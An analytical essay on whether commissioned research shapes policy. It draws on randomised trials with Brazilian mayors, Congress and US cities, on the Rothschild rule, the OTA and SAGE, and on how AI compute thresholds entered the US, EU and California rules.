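In *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Crowley and Scott report that bills containing certain research terms, such as "longitudinal study", were 65% more likely to pass out of committee. This seems to be a pattern across bills and not a result of the trial. Experienced sponsors with large staffs may both cite more studies and get more bills through, and bills on dull subjects may be both more likely to mention such studies and easier for committees to pass.

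The programme had a clearer effect on the researchers. Those in the comparison group reported dealing with policymakers less often as the trial went on, while those in the programme kept up their contact. This matters for the supply-driven route, which depends on researchers continuing even when little comes of it. But the team was testing its own programme, so it would be good for outsiders to repeat the trial. A later randomised trial, reported in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023), examined state legislators' use of research in public discourse, which is even further removed from legislation.

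### What US cities did with trials they had agreed to run

If governments use research because they asked for it, cities that test their own letters should be among the most likely to use the results. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public services, opened a North American office in 2015 to help midsized US cities run trials. A city department would choose a problem, such as unpaid traffic fines, and work with the team to design new versions of a letter, email or text message. They then sent each resident a version chosen at random and compared the responses. The team's advice was free, and the city paid for staff time and postage.

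*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) covers 73 of these trials, including the ones that failed, run with 67 departments in 30 cities between 2015 and 2019. On average, the new messages raised the response the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%. For a year from March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues asked every department whether it had used the tested message after the trial ended. Cities had done so in 20 of the 73 cases (27%).

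| Trials | Cities that kept the new message |
|---|---|
| Message had no effect or a negative one | 25% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 30% |
| City had already been sending a message of this kind | 67% (14 of 21) |
| City sent the message for the first time in the trial | 12% (6 of 52) |

The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% for the third with the largest, but with so few trials that could be chance. Larger cities and cities with a certificate for using data well were slightly more likely to adopt. The adoption rate was 33% where someone from the trial still worked in the department and 19% elsewhere, a difference that could also be chance.

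Cities were more likely to adopt a message if they had already been sending that kind of letter or email before the trial. Researchers, nudge-unit staff and officials who forecast the results expected this to make a difference of 11 percentage points, but the actual difference was 55. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it to inertia. A utility that already posts a monthly bill reminder only has to change the wording, but a new reminder needs a person to send it, a place in the schedule and a manager who wants it. Nobody had arranged these after the trial. Cities that did not adopt a new message nearly always went back to sending nothing, even though two of the messages they dropped had raised responses by more than 20 percentage points.

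Messages were not randomly assigned to be new or already in use, so something other than newness could explain the gap. The team ruled out the cost of printing, because the gap was the same for emails as for paper letters. They also ruled out the possibility that the gap arose because well-run cities were the ones already sending letters, since it also appeared between departments of the same city. Beliefs or politics that the records don't capture could still play a part.

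City staff gave a similar account. When the team asked what would help them adopt a successful message, they ranked priority from decision-makers near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. Staff also remembered the results correctly in 14 of the 15 cases in which they mentioned them years later. Hjort, the lead researcher on the Brazilian study, told Daniela Blei that the findings "remind us that local government agencies are organizations".

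These cities met nearly all of the conditions that Carol Weiss thought a commissioned study needed, and they had settled the legal and political objections before the trial began. Most still did not act on the result. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities got a third of the improvement they would have got by adopting every message that worked.

The count of adopted messages does not include effects on a city's other work. For 22% of the trials, the city said the experience had led it to use similar wording elsewhere or to run its own trials. Cities said this more often when the trial had produced a significant result. These are self-reports, with the usual weaknesses, but officials may have learned something general from strong evidence even when they did not adopt the letter being tested.

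### Cost, conflict and first contact

| | Brazilian mayors | Congressional offices | US cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the first move | Researchers, through the mayors' own association | Programme staff, who then asked about the office's priorities | Departments interested in working with the nudge unit |
| Cost of acting on the research | Low: letters or text messages | Almost nothing: words in a bill | Low: letters, emails or text messages |
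| Political conflict | Little | High in Congress, but an office can word its own bill | Little, since the city settled objections before the trial |
| Outcome | Reminders in use 15 to 24 months later | Research wording in bills introduced | Tested message in use after the trial |
| Result | About 4 points higher after an invitation, 10 after attending | 23.3% more offices | 27% of trials |

The results do not show which route works better, because the Brazilian figure is a gain over what mayors did anyway, while the American one is a share with no comparison group. Still, the American cities had asked for help, designed the messages with the experts and seen them work on their own residents, yet they did not adopt nearly three-quarters of them. Working closely with experts on a question the cities themselves had asked was evidently not enough to ensure adoption. The Brazilian data suggest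 the same. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed them, the session seemed to have had more effect on municipalities that were already sending reminders, though they note that another model could also explain the pattern.

The three studies provide little evidence about capture, because university researchers published all of them and no company stood to lose much from a clearer letter about parking fines.

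### A reminder letter and an AI law

Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are easy to adopt. A mayor can order them without asking many people, they cost little, and they bring money into a budget that the mayor controls. Nearly a third of municipalities already sent them, and several randomised trials, two of them in Latin America, had measured their effects. The team acknowledges that a change in beliefs may be less likely to change policy when a measure is expensive, technically demanding or politically sensitive.

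Regulating frontier AI requires a legislature to pass a law, an agency with staff who can interpret safety tests, and perhaps the cooperation of other governments. The companies that would have to comply can hire lobbyists, and governments are divided over the aim of regulation. The evidence is also weaker, because nobody can randomly assign a licensing system to half the world's countries and compare accident rates. Someone briefing officials on AI therefore has no figure comparable to the 12% gain in tax payments that the Brazilian instructor could cite.

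Under the formula from the Brazilian experiment, however, officials who are unsure of their own view should give a study more weight, and many officials must be unsure about AI. I would not rely much on this, because the officials who bid most for research in Brazil had already run the programme in question, and few governments have any experience of regulating frontier models. Officials who underrate sample size may also give too much weight to a small early study of an AI risk and too little to a larger one that corrects it.

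Some AI measures are more like the letter. A regulator that already collects incident reports from hospitals or banks could add a question about AI, and a ministry could add a safety test to its rules for buying software. If the American cities are a guide, officials will take up research on such changes far more readily than research that calls for a new agency. But a new question on a form would do little about the dangers that worry AI safety researchers most.

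None of these three experiments was about AI. DellaVigna and colleagues list a study by Mehmood, Naseer and Chen of 301 deputy ministers in Pakistan, which looked at training about AI and support for AI in policy. But support is an opinion, and the Brazilian study shows that opinions can often fail to become policy.

A randomised trial of briefings on AI law would also have too few governments to measure an effect on the laws they pass. The trial with 1,818 municipalities barely detected a gain of 4 percentage points, and there are only 50 American states and fewer than 200 national governments. Researchers could randomly assign briefings to individual legislators and count their speeches, bills or votes, as Crowley and colleagues did, but they would have to study laws one case at a time.

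## Three older systems for commissioned advice: the Rothschild rule, the Office of Technology Assessment and SAGE

Three older systems for commissioning scientific advice belong to the demand-driven route, and outsiders have had time to study what went wrong with them. Each broke down at a different point. In the early 1970s Britain adopted the Rothschild rule, under which government departments ordered applied research much as a customer orders goods. The US Congress had its own research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), from 1972 to 1995. British ministers relied on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) during the Covid-19 pandemic.

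### The Rothschild rule

British scientists used to decide among themselves, through research councils, how to spend much of the government's research money. Victor Rothschild, a biologist who had run research at Shell before heading the Cabinet's policy unit, wanted to end this for applied research, meaning research with a practical aim. The Spectator (1971) reported his proposed rule, under which a department, as customer, orders and pays for the research it wants, and the researcher, as contractor, carries it out if possible. Rothschild thought that leaving the country's practical needs to scientists amounted to "scientific roulette", but he was content for them to go on choosing basic research.

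The government accepted the rule in 1972. Each department was to appoint a chief scientist to advise officials on what research they needed. Departments also took over part of the budgets of three research councils to buy applied work. In Hansard's *Government Research and Development*, a speaker in the House of Lords reckoned that Rothschild's own plan left the councils in direct control of more than £75 million of about £109 million a year. Many scientists were still furious. They argued that Rothschild had no evidence that the councils had failed, and that officials would be no better than researchers at predicting the country's needs.

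Maurice Kogan and Mary Henkel, of Brunel University, spent seven years studying the health department's attempt to apply the rule. The department let them into private meetings and showed them internal papers. *Government and Research* (Kogan, Henkel and Hanney, 2006) updates the original 1983 account.

The department already commissioned research before the new rule. By the start of the 1970s it supported 38 research units, typically on six-year rolling contracts, and largely let them choose how to contribute. Under the new rule, its policy divisions became the customers. To help them, the department set up layers of committees and liaison groups, with a twenty-member research committee under the chief scientist to judge priorities and quality.

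Officials could not say what research they needed without a great deal of help. Kogan and colleagues criticise Rothschild for supposing that departments "could state all their requirements from their own sources of knowledge". An official who runs a service knows what is going wrong in it, but needs some knowledge of research to work out which part of the problem a study could resolve. Somebody then has to turn that part into a research question, follow the work and use the answer, and officials already have other jobs. In social policy the data are patchy and people disagree about aims, so Kogan and colleagues think that officials and researchers have to identify the problem together.

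Rothschild had foreseen part of this. The same Lords speaker credited him with recognising that a customer without scientific training needs scientists' help to express its requirements, which is why he wanted chief scientists. But that help is only useful if officials have a requirement to express. The department also did not fill the other post he recommended, a controller to run the research programme, until 1982.

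The rule also depended on contractors being able to refuse work, and Kogan and colleagues found that many could not. In nursing research the department was almost the only source of money, and it was also responsible for the National Health Service, which employed nearly all the nurses. As research funds tightened in the mid-1970s, the two sides bargained less and the department's power over researchers grew. A unit that depends on one customer will find it hard to turn down a poor question or publish an unwelcome answer, so the system was open to capture even if nobody set out to distort a finding. Rothschild's formula specifies who chooses the question and who pays, but not who controls publication.

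The Medical Research Council was in a much stronger position than the nursing researchers. In 1981 the government returned the money that the health department had taken over from it. The article *Rothschild reversed* takes its title from this episode. By then the department had also dismantled part of its committee system, which had become laborious to run.

In Hansard (1974), the minister Edward Short told the Commons that departments now commissioned applied research "fully in accordance with" the rule. Three years later, in Hansard (1977), a member of the Lords was still asking how far departments had adopted the principle, and worried that they were taking on too many small projects at the expense of big ones. Both could be right, since a department could follow the rule in its contracts and still commission the wrong research.

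The rule plainly changed who held the money, but its effect on health policy is harder to establish. The department had bought a lot of research throughout the 1960s, so it would probably have obtained much of the later work without the rule. Kogan and colleagues also suggest that, whatever the contract, scientists have less to offer at the higher levels of policy, where the questions are mostly about values and who gets what.

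The arrangement failed because the customer, the health department, had the money and authority to order research but not enough people who knew what to order. The European Commission's tender on AI risk is also a contract between customer and contractor, but its joint workshops are closer to what Kogan and Henkel thought the health department needed.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s presidents asked Congress to pay for a supersonic airliner, a missile defence system and a fast-growing space programme. Legislators complained that the experts who testified about a project were often the scientists who had thought of it and would spend the money. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 mainly to get technical advice that the president did not control.

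The House changed the makeup of the Office of Technology Assessment's governing board because it was wary of presidential influence. The original bill let the president appoint four members. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, counted the other members he thought the president could sway and warned that Congress would be outvoted seven to four. The final law gave the board six senators and six representatives, half from each party, plus the agency's director, who had no vote.

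By law, only a committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board could also request a study, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). A chair could forward a request from the committee's senior minority member or from a majority of its members. Congress paid for all of OTA's work through an annual budget, which grew from 2 million dollars in 1974 to about 22 million. OTA could publish its reports unless doing so would violate national security law or the board had legal grounds to withhold them. In practice, Congress and the public got the reports at the same time, as The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* describes.

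Russell Peterson, who became director of the Office of Technology Assessment in the late 1970s, tried to let the agency choose more of its own questions. He drew up a list of topics that he thought Congress would need to understand. The committee chairs on the board wanted the agency's limited staff to work on their requests instead, and Peterson left after about a year. His successor, John Gibbons, surveyed committees every year about what they wanted and kept the agency out of most quarrels.

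#### How long the reports took and who used them

In 1992 and 1993, five staff members of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reviewed the agency's work for an internal report, *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993). They examined 18 studies and interviewed current and former congressional staff, one of whom called OTA "by far the best" of the organisations doing similar work. They put the average time for a full study at 24 months. A Congress lasts two years, so a committee chair who asked for a study could have lost the post by the time it arrived.

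Most of the staff they interviewed had time to read only the summary. Eight of the 18 studies had no index, which made it hard to trace a claim back to its evidence. About eight had little or no analysis of the options they set out, such as what each would cost or whether it would work. Project directors said they had put more effort into describing the problem than into solutions, so the studies gave legislators the least help with choosing among the options. The most common methods for developing solutions were brainstorming among the staff and the project director "sitting and thinking".

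OTA was known for not telling Congress what to do. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, says in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that it stopped making recommendations after its first study. The internal reviewers found what could count as recommendations, open or implied, in seven of the 18 studies they examined. They also found that the law had never forbidden recommendations, although many staff thought it had. They counted major or minor lapses of objectivity in seven studies, but heard no complaint that the agency favoured one party.

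Some OTA studies did reach legislation. When Congress was revising the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s, both sides of the committees involved used OTA's staff to work out how specific provisions would affect individual states. Blair also recalls a study of whether the electricity system would break down if Congress opened it to competition. OTA concluded that it would not if Congress went about it carefully, and Congress later did so. The internal reviewers knew of several laws that showed the influence of an OTA study from about five years earlier. These are insiders' accounts, and laws on clean air and electricity already had powerful backers, so OTA more likely shaped the details than caused the laws. The help on clean air also came largely from staff answering questions after their report was out, which fits the interaction model better than a legislator reading a study.

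Outside researchers were less impressed by how Congress used analysis in general. Patashnik (2019), in *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis*, notes that empirical studies have uniformly found that such reports have little independent effect on what legislators do, though he thinks critics expect too much of Congress. Weiss (1989), in *Congressional committees as users of analysis*, drew on interviews with committee staff. They knew of a lot of analysis and used it mainly for political advantage, but they also took it seriously as a warning of problems and as guidance on particular issues. She found little sign that it changed how they thought about a problem, which fits poorly with her earlier view that such conceptual use is the usual kind.

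#### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress. Sternberg's *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress* reports that the House narrowly voted in June 1995 to save a smaller OTA by moving it into the Library of Congress. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the move would harm the library's research service. Congress closed the agency that September.

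Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, praised OTA's staff but said the reason was that other agencies did the same work. When Congress wanted technology assessments again, however, it asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor, which had to build up the capacity to do them, and this counts against his claim. GAO produced 16 assessments from 2002 to 2019 and then announced plans to expand a new science office from 49 analysts to 140. OTA had produced about 750 documents in a little over two decades, though that count includes background papers and workshop proceedings.

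Others blame political revenge. In 1984 OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, which doubted that President Reagan's planned missile shield would work. The conservative Heritage Foundation accused it of political bias and of revealing secrets. Three experts whom Gibbons chose to review the paper supported it, and OTA published more reports critical of the shield in 1985 and 1988. Granger Morgan, a former OTA staff member, told the CSRL (2026), a consumer advocacy group, that such prominent work had got the agency into trouble. Blair, who also worked there, doubts that it was the main cause. OTA's budget kept growing faster than inflation until 1992, which supports Blair's view.

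The political scientist Bruce Bimber argues in *The Death of an Agency* (1998) that OTA's weakness made it a target. He describes the closure as a symbolic act by a Congress that wanted to look thrifty but could not take on anyone powerful. OTA had a tiny budget, little public profile and no group of supporters to defend it. Its $22 million budget was less than 1% of the $2.4 billion that Congress spent on itself, according to AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995). Closing it still let the new majority say that it had abolished a whole agency.

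Bimber's earlier book, *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, explains how OTA came to be so neutral. Experts who serve one leader, as a president's advisers do, tend to become partisans. OTA answered to committees led by people with conflicting aims, and it could keep the support of them all only by not taking sides. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) attributes OTA's closure to this neutrality, which left the agency with few enemies but also with nobody who would fight for it. The essay suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with one party's support. That seems doubtful, because its most likely protectors were the Democrats, who had just lost control of Congress.

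Neutrality can't be the whole explanation either, since the Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office were also neutral and survived. The research service answers questions from any member, so every new legislator soon has a reason to want it. The budget office estimates what bills will cost, which Congress needs for its procedures. OTA served mostly committee leaders, and Congress could pass any bill without consulting it. When about a third of the members changed in the 1994 elections and the committees got new chairs, few of the people in charge had ever used OTA. Its slowness would have made this worse, since a new member could have waited two years for a first result.

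OTA was dispensable because no decision had to pass through it, even though it had a real customer, good staff and wide freedom to publish. After it closed, Congress asked the National Academies for more studies, but the number of requests soon fell back to about its earlier level. Legislators evidently managed without a replacement, though nobody can tell how much better their laws would have been with one. According to AIP, the Republican chair of the House science committee said at a 2006 hearing that Congress had often lacked political will more than analysis.

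The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive the agency just by funding it. In 2019 the House voted to give it 6 million dollars, but the final budget left the money out.

### SAGE and the Covid-19 emergency

SAGE had the access that OTA lacked. It is a temporary committee that the British government calls together in an emergency to advise the ministers in charge of the response. It first met on Covid-19 in January 2020 and met more than a hundred times in all. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, chaired it together. Most participants were academics who gave their time unpaid, and the government supplied the secretariat. Other groups of modellers and behavioural scientists sent it their work.

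The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, reported in July 2024 on how well the country had prepared and in November 2025 on ministers' decisions. The second report concluded that SAGE had given high-quality advice at great speed, but that the government had made the advice less useful by failing to state its aims clearly.

A modeller can't recommend a policy without knowing the government's objective. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people will need a hospital bed if schools close on a given date, but whether to close them depends on how many deaths ministers will accept and what they will give up to prevent more. Flattening the peak of an epidemic requires different calculations from stopping the virus spreading. In the early weeks ministers had not clearly chosen between those aims, so scientists were estimating the effects of measures without knowing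 which aim the measures were meant to serve.

The Inquiry found a similar problem before the pandemic. Officials had planned mainly for influenza and asked their advisory groups about influenza. An adviser who only answers the customer's questions can answer each one correctly while the customer prepares for the wrong disease. Ministers also heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did too little to challenge it, and advisers had too little freedom to raise other possibilities. The Inquiry called the result "groupthink".

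The choice of participants also limited SAGE's advice. Its remit was science, and ministers got their economic advice separately from the Treasury, so no single group compared the health and economic effects of a measure. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services but had limited access to the committee at first. The Inquiry recommended giving them proper representation and recruiting experts openly. In April 2020 the press revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief political adviser, had attended some meetings. The government said that he had not influenced the advice, but outsiders could not check, because it had published neither the minutes nor a list of members. It began publishing both that May. In the same month a former chief scientific adviser, David King, responded to SAGE's secrecy by setting up a rival group called Independent SAGE, which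 met in public and gave advice that nobody in government had requested.

Ministers often told the public that they were "following the science". The phrase blurred responsibility by presenting choices about jobs, schooling and acceptable deaths as if scientists had made them. Whitty told the Inquiry that he and his colleagues were at first pleased to hear it but later found it a millstone. Advisers were publicly blamed, and some were abused, for decisions that were not theirs. The phrase also gave ministers a reason not to explain their own judgement. This was symbolic use of research, even when ministers were doing what the scientists advised.

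They did not always do so. In August 2020 the government paid half the price of restaurant meals, up to 10 pounds a head, to help the hospitality trade. Vallance told the Inquiry he and his colleagues had not heard about the scheme before ministers announced it, and that it would obviously have increased the risk of infection. On 21 September SAGE listed a short lockdown, or "circuit breaker", among the measures that ministers should consider at once. Ministers chose milder ones, and England went into a second national lockdown on 5 November. The Inquiry thought a circuit breaker in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented that lockdown.

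The clearest case for SAGE's influence is March 2020. In the middle of that month, modellers estimated that about a quarter of a million people in Britain could die even with some restrictions. On 16 March the government advised people to stay away from one another, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. Italy had locked down nationally on 9 March and Spain on 14 March, so Britain would very probably have done the same before long without SAGE. But the advice could still change the date, and the Inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave.

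SAGE failed because it was asked too narrow a question. Ministers listened to the committee and it answered quickly, but for weeks nobody asked it how to stop the epidemic rather than slow it. Only ministers could decide the country's objective, though the scientists could have pressed them harder for one. The Inquiry criticised both groups for underestimating the danger in February 2020.

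## Compute thresholds: a research proposal that became law

The compute threshold began with researchers whom no government had asked, whereas SAGE's scientists worked on problems that ministers had given them. A compute threshold is an amount of computation set in a law or order. A company that uses more than that amount to train an AI model takes on extra duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model for dangers. Researchers proposed such a threshold in the summer of 2023. By the end of that year, a US executive order contained one, and European negotiators had agreed on another.

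### What the number counts

Training compute is the total number of calculations that specialised chips perform to train a model. To estimate it, a company multiplies the number of chips by each chip's speed, the share of that speed reached in practice, and the training time in seconds.

Suppose a company has 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. The chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they reach only 40% of that speed. The company trains for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

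25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 operations

That is just under 10^26, the threshold in the American order. The company would cross it with another 16 days of training, and would have crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25 on the twelfth day.

People easily confuse this total with a computer's speed. In its analysis of a California AI bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the threshold in an earlier bill as 10^26 operations *per second*. A computer that fast would be four million times as fast as the one in the example.

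### Why researchers chose compute

Regulators would rather measure danger directly. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that companies often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. The amount of compute is known earlier, because training runs are so expensive that companies plan them in detail.

Compute is also a rough guide to what a model will be able to do. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as its training compute grows, a pattern known as scaling laws. Models that predict better usually have more abilities, some of which can do harm. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute thresholds and adds some practical advantages. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or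 data. A company can't easily evade a threshold by using less compute, because its model would be worse. The cost of compute also keeps small firms below the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a run costs about $70 million at 10^26 operations and about $7 million at 10^25.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the related argument that compute is detectable and comes from a concentrated supply chain.

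Compute thresholds have come closer than most AI proposals to meeting Weiss's conditions for research that settles a decision. A threshold fits into one line of legal text, and officials could adopt it without testing any models. It also carried little political risk, since no company had officially reported a model above the US threshold as of July 2024.

### How 10^26 got into Executive Order 14110

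In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of GovAI and more than 20 co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a paper on regulating advanced AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed government oversight of the most capable models and gave 10^26 operations as an example threshold. Later that month the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies. The commitments covered models more powerful than GPT-4 and others then on the market, and contained no compute figure.

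Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to describe how they protected these models from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

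Between July and October, the White House went from a comparison with named products to a number that researchers had just published. This is better evidence of influence than most cases offer, but officials could have chosen the number without the research. Outsiders estimated that the largest models of the day had used a little more than 10^25 operations, so an official who wanted a threshold above all of them might well have picked the next power of ten. Officials were also used to regulating by computing power. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department had used chip speed to decide which chips American companies could not sell to China.

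Some links between the research and the order are on record. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, had written in 2020, as a researcher at Georgetown University, that computing power, data and algorithms were the three inputs to AI. In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had played a key part in drafting the order and had advanced provisions that included the reporting duties for the most powerful systems. The report relied on a recording of an internal RAND meeting and on a researcher who knew how the order was drafted. According to Politico, government security agencies had asked RAND for analysis of catastrophic AI risks, so RAND's role is an example of the demand-driven route.

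The money came largely from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds GovAI and gave RAND more than 15 million dollars that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Few people had worked on the question before 2023, and Open Philanthropy had funded many of them, so an official who wanted advice would probably have met its grantees anyway. This weakens any claim that the donor bought a clause in a presidential order. *Frontier AI Regulation* was a more obvious route for regulatory capture because some of its co-authors worked for the firms to be regulated, but they published openly and the proposal added to those firms' duties.

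Without the research, the government would probably still have imposed some reporting duty, because it had already persuaded companies to promise to run safety tests and share information about risks. The researchers most plausibly supplied the threshold that determined which models the duty covered, which is a narrow kind of instrumental use.

Officials adopted compute thresholds when they were a plausible proposal that nobody had tested, and most of the careful analysis came later. Heim and Koessler published their defence of thresholds in 2024, called the literature "relatively scarce", and found only a few earlier papers that suggested using them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* credits the approach to Heim and Koessler as well as to Anderljung and colleagues. That is fair as a scholarly citation, but Heim and Koessler's paper appeared after both the American order and the European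 deal, so it can't have caused either.

### Europe and the American states

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no compute threshold, and neither did the European Parliament's version of June 2023. The threshold of 10^25 appeared in the deal that negotiators reached that December, about six weeks after Biden's order. They may have borrowed the idea from Washington, from the researchers or from both, and the sequence of events isn't enough to tell which. The American threshold was above every model then known, while the lower European one probably covered several models already in use, including GPT-4. GovAI's best-documented role in Brussels, Anderljung's work on the Code of Practice, came after the threshold became law.

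The order's influence on California is much easier to document. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, covers any foundation model trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", which is the order's own phrase. The rest of the definition is nearly identical to the order's. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) says the law made California the first state to regulate frontier developers directly. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that SB 53 inspired them.

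Citations are weaker evidence of influence than copied wording. The Assembly committee's analysis refers readers to five pages on the problems of defining a frontier model in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study the governor commissioned. But it also cites *AI 2027* in a footnote on when AI might match human abilities, and nothing in the bill depends on that forecast.

Lawmakers and researchers differed on which training compute to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the first and largest stage, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% and many different firms might do it. The EU's text, which negotiators had settled before Heim and Koessler published their paper, counts later stages as well, as does California's, which legislators wrote a year after the paper. The lawmakers' choice has held up better, because companies have since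 put far more compute into reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training.

Two people who worked on the idea have since worked for or advised California's government. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has moved from Oxford to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, was one of four experts who advised on a state review of AI safety law in November 2026, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Both roles came too late to explain the threshold, but they may affect how the state applies it.

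### Does compute measure risk?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, was another co-author of the 2023 paper. A year later she became the best-known critic of compute thresholds, arguing that fixed ones are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her and lists several ways in which a developer could stay below a line and still have a powerful model:

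- Better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute each year.
- Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, passes on much of the larger model's ability cheaply.
- Fine-tuning can add abilities for less than 1% of the compute that pre-training took.
- A model can also use more compute when it answers, for example by reasoning at length or by trying many answers and keeping the best.

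The philosopher Toby Ord develops the last point in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If extra compute at the time of use can make a model trained below the threshold as capable as those trained above it, a threshold on training compute doesn't cover that model. Ord notes a limit to this, since a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of the compute if given 100,000 times as much. But a threshold that counted compute at the time of use would depend on what each customer did with the model, which no company could work out before release.

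Heim and Koessler accept much of the criticism. They link compute to risk through three imperfect correlations: compute with prediction error, error with ability, and ability with harm. The last may be the weakest, because harm also depends on who wants to attack and how well society can defend itself. They are also unsure whether the order's separate threshold for biology makes sense, since specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models and there is little evidence for scaling laws in that field.

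They reply that a threshold should only be a first filter. Crossing it should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine what safeguards a company needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position, calling compute a "very imperfect proxy" that should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. Regulators elsewhere also use crude first filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, puts stricter duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, whether or not a platform has done any harm.

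This answers only half of the objection. If a harmless model crosses the line, tests can clear it and the company loses some time and money. If a dangerous model stays below the line, nobody has to test it, so the filter's value depends on not missing dangerous models. The EU Act partly addresses this, because the Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. California's SB 53 has no such provision. Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it, and the final version leaves out models below the compute threshold.

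So far the filter has probably not missed the most capable models, which still use the most compute. The leading ones now take roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The criticism is stronger for slightly less capable models, which need less compute to make every year.

### Moving the line

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, because models need less compute to reach the same ability. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because each year more companies, including smaller ones, cross a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. One alternative is a moving definition, such as every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which the same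 paper forecasts would cover only about 14 to 16 models a year. But a model that was worrying in 2026 could then drop out of scope by 2028 without having changed.

All three governments left room for updating, with very different procedures.

| Rule | Line | Who can change it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | The Commerce Secretary | Revoked in January 2025 |
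| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25, which a company can contest | The Commission, by delegated act | In force |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | The legislature, after yearly advice | In force |

The EU has the quickest surviving procedure for updating its compute threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without going through the full legislative process, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation, but legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns. The final law requires the state's technology department to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature doesn't have to act on the recommendations.

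California must now revisit compute thresholds, an idea that researchers had pushed, every year. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department's recommendations should favour definitions that companies can apply before training, that are simple to work out, and that outsiders can verify. Those are three of the six advantages that Heim and Koessler claimed for compute in 2024. The overlap doesn't prove that the bill's drafters had read their work, but any rival measure will be judged by criteria that suit compute. The department must also hear from academics, industry and others, and it took public comments until June 2026.

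### After the revocation

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had been in force for less than 15 months. The revocation ended the duty to report large training runs. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports regular but never finished it. In its last days, the Biden administration had also put a 10^26 threshold into export controls on AI models, and the new administration abandoned those controls in May 2025. Eight months after the revocation, California's legislators wrote the order's definition into a statute in the same words.

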